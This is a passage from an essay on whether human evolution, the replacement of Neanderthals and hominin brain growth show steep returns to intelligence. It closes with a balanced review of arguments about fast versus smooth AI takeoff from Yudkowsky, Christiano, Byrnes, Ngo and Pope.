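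If Henrich's model of skill loss is right, a larger population could have given *Homo sapiens* better technology without better brains. In 2016 William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki added a feedback in which better culture supports a larger population, which in turn improves the culture. With this feedback, a group with enough of a cultural lead could replace a larger one. This applies explanation C to two kinds of human, but it doesn't explain how *Homo sapiens* got the lead.

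Neanderthals might also have died out without *Homo sapiens* playing any part. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* describes simulations that leave *Homo sapiens* out. An Allee effect is a fall in births because a population is too sparse for people to find mates or help one another. In simulated populations of 50 to 5,000, inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest. Adding Allee effects and random swings in births, deaths and sex ratios could wipe out even the largest within 10,000 years. But Neanderthals had lived in small populations since about 400,000 years ago, so a risk that large should have eliminated them much earlier, unless something, such as the arrival of *Homo sapiens*, had recently made their groups smaller or more isolated.

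Absorption requires many *Homo sapiens* to join Neanderthal groups and have children there. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* models a population of a few thousand Neanderthals that repeatedly receives small groups of immigrants from a population too large to be depleted by their departure. If newcomers make up a share m of the population in each generation, the Neanderthal share of ancestry after t generations is (1 − m)^t. When m is 1%, the Neanderthal share falls to 2% after about 390 generations, or just under 10,000 years.

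The 1–2% Neanderthal ancestry in living Eurasians fits a merger in which *Homo sapiens* outnumbered Neanderthals by 50 or 100 to one, although selection later removed some Neanderthal DNA. The genomes of late Neanderthals fit a merger less well. In 2018 Mateja Hajdinjak and colleagues sequenced five Neanderthals who lived between about 47,000 and 39,000 years ago and found no sign of recent *Homo sapiens* ancestors. Five people are too few to represent a continent, but if Neanderthals were being gradually absorbed, such ancestry should have been common by then.

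### Replacement without any advantage

Kolodny and Feldman asked whether migration and luck alone could explain why *Homo sapiens* replaced Neanderthals. In their model, Europe and the nearby Levant have room for a fixed number of bands. At each step, one band dies out at random and a copy of another takes its place. Neanderthal and *Homo sapiens* bands are equally likely to die out or be copied. Once every ten steps on average, a *Homo sapiens* band also arrives from Africa and may take the empty place instead. In the main version, no Neanderthals migrate the other way, and the two species don't interbreed.

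Under these rules, the Neanderthals always lose eventually, because new *Homo sapiens* bands can keep arriving from Africa, but no Neanderthals can return once their last band dies out. When an African band gains a foothold among 100 European bands, its descendants have only about a 1% chance of taking over, but migration continues until one band's descendants succeed. The average time to replacement grows with the square of the number of bands.

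The result is less certain if Neanderthals can also migrate to Africa. If bands of both species are equally likely to migrate, the odds in favour of the species with the larger population are roughly the square of the ratio of the two populations. *Homo sapiens* would win about 80% of the time if Africa had twice as many bands, and about 99% of the time if it had ten times as many. At the ten-to-one ratio, each Neanderthal band would have to be 100 times as likely to migrate as each *Homo sapiens* band for the two species to have equal chances.

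Kolodny and Feldman then compared the model's speed of replacement with the archaeological record, assuming that the species overlapped for 12,000 years. With 5,000 people in bands of 50, replacement by chance would usually take longer than that only if each territory changed hands less than once in about 500 years, or in less than 5% of generations. In recent traditional societies, the rate ranges from 2% to 30% a generation, but most of those groups farmed and were larger than the bands in the model.

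If the overlap lasted only 5,000 years, the same number of changes per territory would have to fit into less time, and the minimum rate would rise to about 12% a generation. That rate is within the recorded range, but it leaves less room for chance. Better radiocarbon dates could therefore weaken the model considerably by shortening the overlap.

The model also assumes one-way migration or a larger African population. A cognitive advantage could explain both, if *Homo sapiens* were numerous and kept entering new places because they were more capable. But Africa was also much larger and warmer than ice-age Europe, so a larger population there does not require better minds. The rise in population density after the replacement is harder to explain by chance alone, since two equal species should use the land equally well. Kolodny and Feldman present their model only as a baseline that other explanations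 have to beat, and I think it succeeds as one.

### Two species with brains near ape size

Two other extinct humans, both with small brains, also help show how much brain size matters. *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores, stood about 1.1 metres tall, and had a brain of about 420 cubic centimetres, hardly larger than a chimpanzee's. In 2016 Thomas Sutikna and colleagues dated its bones at Liang Bua cave to between 100,000 and 60,000 years ago, and the associated stone tools to between 190,000 and 50,000 years ago.

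The toolmaking is widely accepted, but the evidence for other claims is weaker. According to the first reports, the species also used fire and hunted *Stegodon*, an extinct relative of the elephant. Cut marks suggest that it ate *Stegodon*, but they aren't evidence that it killed the animals. In 2017 Mike Morley and colleagues found clear signs of fire in the cave only from about 41,000 years ago, so *Homo sapiens* probably made those fires.

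One leading theory is that *Homo floresiensis* descended from *Homo erectus*, an earlier human with a brain about twice as large, and became smaller on an island with limited food. If so, natural selection there favoured a smaller brain, and the species still made stone tools for hundreds of thousands of years. This would be evidence that returns to intelligence are not steep in every environment. Alternatively, its ancestors may always have had small brains.

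*Homo naledi*, from the Rising Star cave in South Africa, had a brain of about 465 to 610 cubic centimetres. It lived between 335,000 and 236,000 years ago, so it may have shared Africa with early *Homo sapiens*. In 2023 Lee Berger and colleagues claimed that it had buried its dead, used fire and engraved the cave walls. Reviewers found the evidence inadequate. María Martinón-Torres and colleagues argued that the bodies could have reached their positions without burial and that nobody had dated the engravings. In 2024 Kimberly Foecke and colleagues reanalysed the soil and found no clear difference between the supposed graves and the sediment around them. Berger's team published a longer defence in 2025, but the dispute continues.

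*Homo naledi*, a small-brained human, survived in Africa long after larger-brained humans had evolved, which does not fit a simple rule that larger brains quickly bring dominance. If the species also buried its dead, the behaviour required neither a large brain nor, probably, much help from *Homo sapiens*. Brain organization would then matter more than size, as Yudkowsky thinks.

### Would a small cognitive edge prove steep returns?

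If *Homo sapiens* thought slightly better than Neanderthals, and this decided which group survived, then returns to intelligence were steep in one sense, because a small difference in ability separated the survivors from the extinct. A small reproductive advantage would have been enough. If *Homo sapiens* left 2% more descendants than Neanderthals in each generation of 25 years, their share of the combined population would rise from 1% to 99% in about 11,600 years. For the same change to happen in 5,000 years, the advantage would have to be about 4.7%.

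Chance matters less as the contest gets larger. If two species start with n bands each and one is better at replacing lost bands by a proportion s, its probability of winning is

1 / (1 + (1 + s)^(−n))

With 50 bands on each side, the side with a 1% advantage wins 62% of the time, and a side with a 5% advantage wins 92% of the time. With 500 bands on each side, even a 1% advantage is enough to win more than 99% of the time. Kolodny and Feldman similarly estimate that chance could outweigh an advantage of up to 1% when only hundreds of people were in contact, but that across a whole continent it could outweigh only a far smaller advantage.

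However, greater intelligence can bring steep returns in a contest without bringing steep returns in power. An advantage of 2% over a rival for the same land can eliminate the rival without giving the winner farms or factories. After Neanderthals disappeared, *Homo sapiens* remained hunter-gatherers for almost 30,000 years. The replacement could therefore support the claim that a slightly more capable competitor can displace another, while providing little evidence of how much absolute power a better brain brings.

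If population size, inbreeding or chance decided the outcome, the replacement does not support steep returns to individual ability. It would instead show that a species could have brains as large as ours, fire, glue and perhaps ornaments, and still have only a few thousand members and no protection against bad luck. Explanation C could still be right, because small populations also limit how much culture can accumulate.

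Ancient DNA offers one way to tell whether *Homo sapiens* replaced Neanderthals through a strong advantage or by chance. With a strong advantage, the *Homo sapiens* share of the population should rise steadily once they are established, whereas by chance it could reach a substantial level and fall again. Some evidence already points to such reversals. *Homo sapiens* lived in the Levant by 120,000 years ago and interbred with some Neanderthals about 100,000 years ago, long before the final replacement. But if *Homo sapiens* gained their advantage later, these early failures cannot be used to assess it, so evidence from Europe between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago would be more useful.

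Dates could also help explain why Neanderthals died out. If they were already disappearing from regions that *Homo sapiens* had not reached, inbreeding or climate would look more likely. If they survived until *Homo sapiens* arrived and then vanished everywhere within a few centuries, chance would be an unlikely explanation. To show that the advantage was cognitive, researchers would also need evidence that the relevant genes affect thinking. That might come from much larger biobanks that include more people of African and Asian descent and measure speech and reasoning, which the UK Biobank does only in part.

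## Does human evolution show that returns to brainpower stayed high?

The replacement of Neanderthals came at the end of a longer period of brain growth. *Australopithecus*, a group of hominins that lived in Africa between about four and two million years ago, had a brain of roughly 450 cubic centimetres, about the size of a great ape's. Modern human brains are three times as large, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. Yudkowsky takes this growth as evidence that extra brainpower kept bringing substantial benefits. His argument concerns the period when brains were changing, so it does not credit brain growth with farms and factories, which came much later.

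### Why brains grew instead of shrinking

An animal's body divides a limited supply of energy among the brain, the immune system and everything else. Yudkowsky reasons that if an extra calorie did more for survival and reproduction in the immune system than in the brain, natural selection would favour animals whose brains used less energy. In the long run, the last calorie used by each organ should therefore bring the same benefit. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so thinking must have been very useful to our ancestors.

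Suppose a mutation makes the brain more efficient, so that it does the same work with 19% of the body's energy. The species could evolve a smaller brain and save the energy, or keep the larger brain and think more. Yudkowsky compares this to buying more efficient light bulbs. People whose rooms are already bright enough will spend less on lighting, but others may light so many more rooms that they spend more, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. If hominins had already been clever enough for their way of life, better mental algorithms should have led to smaller brains. Brains grew instead, so he concludes that larger brains still improved thinking appreciably, and that better thinking still improved fitness, the number of descendants an individual leaves.

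This is a weaker conclusion than steep returns, and a simple model shows how much weaker. Let B be the size of the brain, a its efficiency and c the cost of each unit of brain. If the benefit of thinking is (a × B)^θ, where θ is an elasticity between 0 and 1, the brain size that maximises benefit minus cost is proportional to

(a^θ / c)^(1 / (1 − θ))

Brains can grow a great deal even when returns diminish considerably. With θ = 0.5, twice as much thinking brings only 41% more benefit. Yet if efficiency triples, the best brain size triples too, and the animal does nine times as much thinking for three times the benefit.

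If each doubling of thinking adds the same benefit (logarithmic returns), more efficient algorithms do not change the best brain size. They reduce it only if returns diminish faster than that. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore evidence against logarithmic or worse returns, as he intended, but it is compatible with an elasticity well below 1.

Even this assumes that brains grew because their algorithms improved. In the logarithmic case, the brain would also triple in size if the burden of maintaining each unit fell by two-thirds. Hominins did find ways to get more energy. *Shrunken Social Brains?* describes the view that cooking fuelled brain growth by making more energy available from food. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, treat diet as a constraint that primates had to overcome, and they look elsewhere for the reason large brains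 were useful. Easier access to energy could make brains grow despite sharply diminishing returns, as long as a larger brain was still of some use.

### Did growth speed up?

Yudkowsky adds that a graph of hominin brain size against time looks linear or somewhat steeper than linear. If each improvement had been harder to find or less useful than the last, he would expect growth to have slowed.

*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024), the largest recent analysis, supports his reading of the graph. The team collected 285 fossil brain volumes. Because the dates, species and body weights of many fossils are uncertain, they analysed 1,000 versions of the data with different plausible values. After allowing for body weight, they found that brains grew gradually within species, and faster in later species than in earlier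 ones. This is evidence against the older view that brains grew in short bursts separated by long periods without change. Body weight is the weak point of the analysis, because it was missing for 184 of the 285 specimens and the team had to draw values from related fossils. An earlier analysis, *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, also found that accelerating growth fitted the hominin data best.

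Other researchers see a less regular pattern. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reports that brains grew about fourfold over seven million years, from 350 to 1,499 millilitres, but emphasises long periods of stasis. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* finds a steep upturn when *Homo* appeared, about 2.5 million years ago.

The strongest challenge comes from Hubbe and Harvati (2026). In *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, they measured 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls and compared six models of how skulls changed. The main trend in braincase shape best fitted a random walk, in which each change is as likely to go one way as the other. Overall braincase size best fitted stasis. Steady selection for larger brains had little support. If they are right, brains may have grown more because constraints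 such as limited energy loosened than because cleverer individuals had a steady advantage.

But the data could hardly have supported a complicated model. The line leading to living humans had only six groups of skulls, the earliest of which contained two fossils, and the method penalises models with more parameters. Before this penalty was applied, steady selection fitted the main shape trends better than the simpler models did. Hubbe and Harvati also measured the outside of the skull, and they acknowledge that their tests could have missed bursts of selection. Their results make it unsafe to treat the growth curve as a record of constant selection, but they don't show that selection was absent.

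Accelerating growth would not prove that returns were rising either. Yudkowsky points out that as hominins relied more on their brains, selection on intelligence probably became stronger. Stronger selection would speed up growth even if each improvement brought the same benefit.

He does set a lower limit on returns, because if they had fallen far enough, useful mutations would hardly ever have spread. Slightly helpful mutations usually die out by chance, and one that succeeds takes about 2 × ln(N) / s generations to spread through a population of N, where s is the proportional gain in fitness. In a population of 500,000, that is 875 generations for an advantage of 3% and about 8,750 for one of 0.3%. But this limit is low, because there have been around 240,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees and many mutations can spread at once. It also applies to fitness, and a tiny improvement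 in thinking can raise fitness a lot.

### The missing rivals

Yudkowsky argues that if returns to intelligence diminished, other species should have been catching up with humans. Chimpanzees should have managed the easy early steps while hominins made slow progress on the hard later ones. He compares intelligence with poison, which millions of species have, though none has taken over the world by being far more poisonous than the rest.

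A hundred thousand years ago, humans had close rivals. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* finds that brains enlarged separately in at least three lineages of *Homo*, and Neanderthal brains were as large as ours. This looks like the close competition that Yudkowsky expects under diminishing returns. The rivals then died out, but that is little evidence of whether returns diminished, because a slight advantage is enough to eliminate a competitor, and chance may be enough too.

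The fact that chimpanzees did not join the race is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a larger brain helps some animals more than others. *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* lists birds, bats, elephants and hippopotamuses among the groups in which some lineages appear to have evolved smaller brains. Chimpanzees may have stayed as they were because a small improvement in brainpower would have helped them little in their way of life, however much it helped hominins.

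### When only the relative size matters

Natural selection favors individuals who leave more descendants than others, whether or not the species as a whole gains anything. Suppose two foragers compete for 100 units of food, which they split in proportion to how much food each spends on brainpower. If both spend 10 units, each gets 50. If one spends an eleventh unit, that forager gets 52.4, a gain of 2.4 units for one more spent. The other then benefits from spending more too, and the increases stop only when each spends 25. Each still gets 50 units but has only 25 left after subtracting what was spent on brainpower. Both could have kept nearly 50 if their brains had stayed small.

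Yudkowsky's energy argument would be correct about these foragers, since each increase in brain size was worthwhile, yet there is no more food at the end than at the beginning. He recognises a similar problem with sexual selection. If everyone prefers the cleverest available mate, being very slightly cleverer can bring a large reward, and he accepts that we should discount such fitness gains. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* identifies social competition as one of the two main theories of how brain growth could have led to further brain growth, along with cumulative culture.

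The best evidence that rivalry was not the main cause is a model in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018). Simulated females divide their energy among growing a brain, growing the rest of the body and reproducing. The brain uses a lot of energy, but it stores skills for getting more. A female may use these skills against nature, alone or with a partner, against another individual, or with a partner against another pair. González-Forero and Gardner searched for the mixture of these challenges that would produce human-sized brains and bodies.

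| Challenge | Best share for *Homo sapiens* |
|---|---|
| Alone against nature | 60% |
| With a partner against nature | 30% |
| With a partner against another pair | 10% |
| Against another individual | 0% |

In the model, competition between individuals sometimes made brains larger, but bodies then became too small. When rivals were very clever, food could become so hard to get that the best strategy was to reproduce early and hardly grow a brain. Cooperation made brains smaller because partners could rely on each other's skills. If the model is right, larger brains mostly helped people deal with nature, where real ability counts, and this supports Yudkowsky's argument.

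The same model supports him less on the size of the returns. In every scenario that produced a hominin-sized brain, the benefit of additional skill diminished. Human-sized brains evolved only when it diminished slowly, so that a young person who already had many skills could still gain by learning more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture made this possible by giving people many useful skills to learn. In the simulations, the change from quickly to slowly diminishing returns comes between *Homo erectus* and the later, larger-brained *Homo heidelbergensis*. This roughly matches when toolmaking began to exceed what people could invent alone.

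These percentages are the values that made the model's adult brains and bodies match the fossils, so the match is weak evidence for them. A later comparison, *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025), reports that the model gets some of the routes to these sizes wrong. For example, the simulated *Homo habilis* brain swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before settling at a realistic size.

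The model also casts doubt on the first step of the energy argument. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, found that brains in the model grew without direct selection for brain size, because the genes that enlarged them also increased the number of mature egg follicles, which determined fertility. Evolution could produce only the combinations of traits that development allowed, so it need not stop at the point where an extra calorie would be equally useful in every organ. By the time brains reached modern human size, slightly smaller ones would have increased fitness.

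This result follows largely from the model's assumptions. The model holds survival constant and makes fertility depend directly only on follicles, which rules out direct selection on the brain. But a brain that helps its owner get food, and so grow more follicles, still brings a return in the ordinary sense. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles find that this indirect benefit was usually positive in the early stages of growth and slightly negative near the end. If that is right, brain growth is good evidence that returns were useful in early *Homo*, but not that they remained high at our own brain size.

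Culture could have raised the return to a larger brain without any improvement in how individuals think. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, a brain's size limits how much useful knowledge it can hold, and individuals acquire knowledge alone or from others. A large memory has little value if nobody nearby knows much. As a group's knowledge grows, larger brains become more useful, and they can preserve still more knowledge. A population that lost its knowledge or copied it less accurately would evolve smaller brains. In Yudkowsky's argument, better mental algorithms make extra brain tissue worth having, and here accumulated knowledge has the same effect. Explanations A and C therefore both predict brain growth.

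It is hard to test which account is right. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* notes that almost any skill could drive the cultural process if it is demanding, hard to learn without accurate copying, and helpful to reproduction. Dunbar and Shultz object that toolmaking hardly changed for long periods and does not track brain size well. They also point out that nearly all the evidence in this field is correlational, and that every major theory of primate brain growth has some evidence for it.

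### Have human brains stopped growing, or shrunk?

Human brains have not kept growing as human power has increased, and they may have shrunk. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the decrease at about 10%, or 100–150 millilitres, over the last 10,000 years. *Shrunken Social Brains?* reports that the decrease was larger than the reduction in body size would explain.

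Researchers disagree about whether human brains shrank. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues dated the decrease to about 3,000 years ago and suggested that people could manage with smaller brains once they shared knowledge in complex societies. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no decrease. They objected that over half of the skulls came from the last century, so few came from the period when brains supposedly shrank. DeSilva's team replied in 2023 that brains had shrunk and that only the date and cause remained open.

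Whether human brains shrank or stayed the same size, the fossil record is limited in what it can show about returns to intelligence. If they shrank, natural selection may have begun to favour saving energy over more thought, as Yudkowsky's argument predicts once returns diminish sharply. If they stayed the same size, they had still stopped growing before the largest gains in human power. Yudkowsky accepts that the fitness benefits of larger brains may have levelled off recently. The need for a baby's head to fit through the birth canal could also explain why brains stopped growing, but he doubts that this was a firm limit because some people have unusually large heads and did not endanger their mothers at birth.

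### Brain size and test scores

Differences among living people indicate more directly what brain size alone does. Yudkowsky used a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and IQ. In 2022 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined results from more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. Squaring this gives about 0.06, so brain size accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in IQ scores.

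Some of this correlation could reflect childhood nutrition or illness, which might affect both brain size and test scores. Comparing siblings removes many differences between families. James Lee and colleagues did this in 2019 with 1,022 people and still found a correlation of 0.18, so a larger brain probably improves test scores a little.

With a correlation of 0.24 between brain size and IQ, a brain one standard deviation larger, or about 125 millilitres, goes with an IQ about 3.6 points higher. A chimpanzee's brain is about 1,000 millilitres smaller than a human's, or eight of these standard deviations. If the same relationship held at that size, a person with a chimpanzee-sized brain would have an IQ about 29 points below average. Many people with an IQ of 71 hold conversations, cook and use money, which no chimpanzee does. The relationship may not hold so far outside the normal range,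 but the calculation suggests that extra size alone did not turn an ape's mind into a human one. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a 25% increase in brain size cannot be enough to produce superintelligence, because some people already have brains that much larger than average.

### Only successful lineages can ask

There may be many planets where life began but intelligence never evolved, and those planets have no one to observe that outcome. The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is therefore weak evidence of how likely it was to evolve. Carl Shulman and Bostrom analysed this problem in 2012, and Yudkowsky draws on their work to ask whether the step from ape to human could have been extraordinarily difficult.

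He illustrates this with a crowd of lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks. Every lock takes longer than five hours on average, and some take a hundred, so almost everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, the hardest lock took about as long as the easiest, because anyone who spent a typical time on a hard lock ran out of time. Successful lockpickers therefore cannot tell from their own records which locks were hardest. But each lock should have taken a substantial part of the five hours, so one that opened in a few seconds was probably easy.

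The same reasoning can be applied to Earth with illustrative numbers. Suppose intelligence required five such hard steps and the planet remains habitable for five billion years in total. The probability that a particular step took no more than t billion years is

1 − (1 − t / 5)⁵

This is about 0.6% for the six million years since the split from chimpanzees, and about 5% for the 50 million years that Yudkowsky allows between mouse-like ancestors and humans. He concludes that any extraordinarily difficult step probably came earlier, perhaps with the origin of life or of complex cells.

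So luck could have played a large part. A step that takes 50 million years on average would still happen within six million years about 11% of the time. The calculation also depends on disputed assumptions about how to reason from one's own existence.

A similar bias affects estimates of the returns to intelligence. If larger brains brought modest benefits to most lineages and enormous power to one, only members of that lineage would write about those returns. Other large-brained animals are a useful check because their inclusion in the sample doesn't depend on having built a civilisation, and none of them is dominant in the way humans are.

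### Will the advantage last?

Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that it is too early to call general intelligence an evolutionary success. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have changed little in over 450 million. Survivors of mass extinctions tended to have small bodies and varied diets, and Klotz finds no sign that intelligence helped. Humans have also invented ways to destroy themselves, such as nuclear weapons, and Klotz considers this a risk built into general intelligence.

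He distinguishes the success of individuals from the survival of species. Birds with relatively larger brains die less often, but larger-brained mammal species are at greater risk of extinction, partly because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. Selection could therefore keep enlarging brains that benefited each generation, even as the species became more vulnerable. Yudkowsky's energy argument would reveal the benefit to individuals but not the added risk to the species.

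The comparison with horseshoe crabs is less fair. Horseshoe crabs are a group of species, while *Homo sapiens* is a single species whose ancestors survived the same mass extinctions. No species alive during those extinctions could store food for years or track an approaching asteroid. Klotz's argument is strongest as a warning about which measure to choose, since a species can be powerful for 300,000 years without lasting long by evolutionary standards.

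## Does the human case predict sudden jumps in AI?

If a small change turned an ape's mind into a human one, a small change to an AI system might also bring a sudden leap in ability. Even if returns to intelligence were steep among hominins, this inference holds only if AI development resembles human evolution in whatever respect caused the leap, and most of the dispute is about whether it does. Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Those who expect a fast takeoff think it could take only months, or even days.

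### The case for a sudden leap

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of AI much smarter than humans. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement, treats the difference between humans and chimpanzees as evidence of at least one threshold effect. The two brains have the same main parts, and humans have no special module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains grew slightly bigger and better with each step, yet an enormous gap in ability opened up. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore not much reassured by smooth AI progress. The next threshold might require a model only three or four times as large, or a completely different design and a decade of research, and they say nobody knows which.

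The idea that size alone is enough is partly testable, because AI models have grown far more than brains did. According to the supplement, OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, and GPT-4, about four years later, had 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate. That is a 1,200-fold increase, equivalent to between five and six successive 3.5-fold increases. The models became much more useful, but none of those steps had an effect like the step from ape to human. Applying the elasticity of 9.4 from the first section to this growth would predict a gain of about 10²⁹ times, and nobody has observed anything like that. Tripling the size of a mind therefore does not reliably transform what it can do, though a threshold could still lie at some larger size.

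Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects the leap to come from a new design. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as more or less one learning method repeated across 100 million similar units. A fairly small genome holds the instructions for building it, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet humans developed farming, computers and rockets without any change to this brain design. People can also get much better at steering an unfamiliar robot within hours, using the same brain design.

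Byrnes predicts that once AI researchers find such a core and it starts doing anything impressive, they will need at most about 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence. He expects this to take no more than about two years, and possibly almost no time. Unlike many who expect a fast takeoff, he doesn't think the AI would have to improve itself first.

The ape comparison fits poorly here because the chimpanzee cortex has the same layers as ours, with the same proportions of cell types. If the core is a learning method built into the cortex, chimpanzees probably have it too. In that case, it can't explain the power gap and isn't enough for great power. Byrnes could answer that chimpanzees have too few neurons, and that engineers could quickly add the equivalent of more neurons. But then the power gap would be evidence about returns to size, and his case for a core would rest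 on how much one human brain can learn.

### What natural selection was favouring

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the most influential reply in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that chimpanzees' ancestors hardly needed to design technology, do science or accumulate culture to survive, so natural selection had done little to improve those abilities. Simple changes that would have improved them greatly may have been available for a long time. Once these abilities began to help hominins survive, natural selection could improve them very quickly.

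*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes two further reasons Christiano gave why selection might miss useful skills. A skill's benefit to distant descendants cannot make selection favour it today. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even if their group gains a great deal.

AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful. If general ability makes a system much more useful, they will accept some loss of speed or a higher cost to get it early, while the system is still weak in other ways. Usefulness should then rise fairly smoothly, although abilities that nobody is trying to improve could still jump.

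Christiano's smooth takeoff would still be extremely fast by ordinary standards. He predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. In a sudden takeoff, weaker AI would never have effects on that scale, and a much stronger system would arrive in a world that still looked fairly normal.

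He also argued that the human case should change people's minds only to a limited extent. Let p be the chance that changing selection would produce a human-like leap even if abilities improve smoothly whenever someone is steadily trying to improve them. A person who considers the human leap should then raise the odds of the rival view, that intelligence itself advances in jumps, by no more than

new odds = old odds × 1 / p

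Someone who initially gave jumps a 25% probability should raise it to at most 40% if p is 50%, and at most 77% if p is 10%. So the dispute is partly about how plausible Christiano's explanation would have seemed to someone who had never heard of humans.

In *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky argued that natural selection favoured human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, not for nuclear engineering. The same brains could also learn metallurgy and nuclear physics. Since natural selection adds only a limited number of genes, he inferred that a fairly small addition to an ape's mind can open up many fields at once. If so, AI developers could find such an addition too.

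He accepted that developers who aim for general ability might well get it earlier, in systems weaker than humans. But he denied that such systems must have large effects for years before stronger ones arrive. An earlier design may contain 95% of the technology and have much less than 10% of the impact. For example, he knew of no cryptocurrency that, a year before Bitcoin, had nearly all of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Laws and institutions can also hide progress. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval takes most of the time.

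Yudkowsky is right that the human case shows that very general minds are possible, whatever selection was favouring, but it is weaker evidence that the step to them is small or sudden. The genetic changes that led to humans could include many thousands of separate adjustments, and hominins did not gain all their abilities at once. They made stone tools for about three million years before they farmed, and Neanderthals had fire and glue but no cities. These species look like the intermediate stages that Christiano's view predicts, although they changed the world much less than we have, as Yudkowsky would expect.

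### Could developers miss a simple change too?

Christiano's reply fails if AI developers also overlook simple, powerful ideas for a long time. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo gave only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every such idea. He pointed out that most of the field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the networks' limits. Nearly all leading AI systems are now based on neural networks. Ngo also doubted that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it.

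Ngo was unsure whether selection pressure explains the human leap. He considered three reasons why other animals lack advanced culture. He gave a 45% probability to the one that best fits Christiano's argument, that selection did not directly favour cultural skills in those animals. He gave 40% to these skills not being very useful without stronger general and social abilities, and 15% to their being too complex to evolve without those abilities. Under either of the last two explanations, which total 55%, an AI system's abilities could jump even if developers were always trying to make it useful, because one ability might suddenly become valuable or attainable once others were good enough.

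Investors and researchers sometimes overlook ideas for many years, even when there is money to be made. Byrnes's examples include wheels on suitcases and a new shape of baseball bat that became popular in 2025. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that carried a million-dollar prize and had been unsolved since 1859. It was proved with AI in November 2026. The long delay supports his point that valuable ideas can stay hidden, but the proof also suggests that existing kinds of AI can help find them, which makes long oversights less likely from now on.

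The size of a jump also depends on how ideas combine with compute, the amount of calculation used to train and run a model. Suppose an idea makes a model ten times as capable for any given amount of compute. If researchers find it early, capability might rise from 1 to 10 on some scale. If they find it after growth in compute has already raised capability to 100, it would rise to 1,000. Progress is smoother if more compute can make up for a missing idea. Ngo suspected that AI had moved away from that situation and towards one where ideas multiply the effect of compute.

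Developers also have less control than Christiano's reply implies. Researchers poorly understand how training shapes the inner workings of a neural network, and developers may not know how to train for the ability they want. They might train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that general ability follows. Natural selection produced human intelligence in a similarly indirect way.

There are good reasons to expect smoother progress than this suggests. Ngo acknowledges that sudden jumps are rare in other technologies, and that people can fill the gaps in what an AI can do. A system that does half of an engineer's job is worth paying for if a human does the rest, whereas an ape with half of the skills it needs to survive will die. A commenter on Ngo's essay agreed that some simple change would probably have helped apes build up culture, but thought the real question was whether humans would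 fail to find similar changes to AI.

Most of the growth in human power came long after brains reached their modern size, as people accumulated knowledge and came into contact with more people. Much of this exchange nonetheless treats the human leap as a change in brains. The human case is a close precedent for AI only if something in AI could do what culture did for humans.

### A gain that may have happened only once

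Vinding thinks the step to symbolic language and cumulative technology cannot be repeated, and also emphasises that it took thousands of years and happened largely between people, through teaching, writing and tools. Improving the design of one machine would not by itself reproduce that step.

Vinding uses chess to question how much room there is above the human level. Players' ratings run from about 300 for a beginner to 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human ever, and he cites estimates of about 3,600 for perfect play. If those are right, Carlsen at his best would score about 1.6% against a perfect opponent, but the rating gap between them is less than a third of the gap between Carlsen and a beginner. Computers took more than four decades, and a million-fold increase in computing power, to get from beating novices to beating the world champion. This slow progress is good evidence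 that machines can pass through the human range slowly. Chess is weaker evidence about the room above that range, because a perfect player can do no better than win every winnable game, while science and engineering have no such obvious limit.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains why the step from little culture to a lot would be so large. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes pass to the next generation. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, it makes about 1.26 billion adjustments in the time natural selection takes to make one. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, knowledge can accumulate about 100,000 times as fast as it does through genes.

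The calculation is crude, because an adjustment in a brain and a generation of selection are not equal amounts of learning. But even if it were wrong by a factor of 100, culture would still be about 1,000 times as fast. Pope argues that individual brains could have improved smoothly all along, and that human power jumped because culture began to preserve what they learned (explanation C). He thinks AI has no comparable bottleneck, because developers train a few large models on knowledge that humans have already accumulated, instead of training billions of short-lived models and discarding what they learn.

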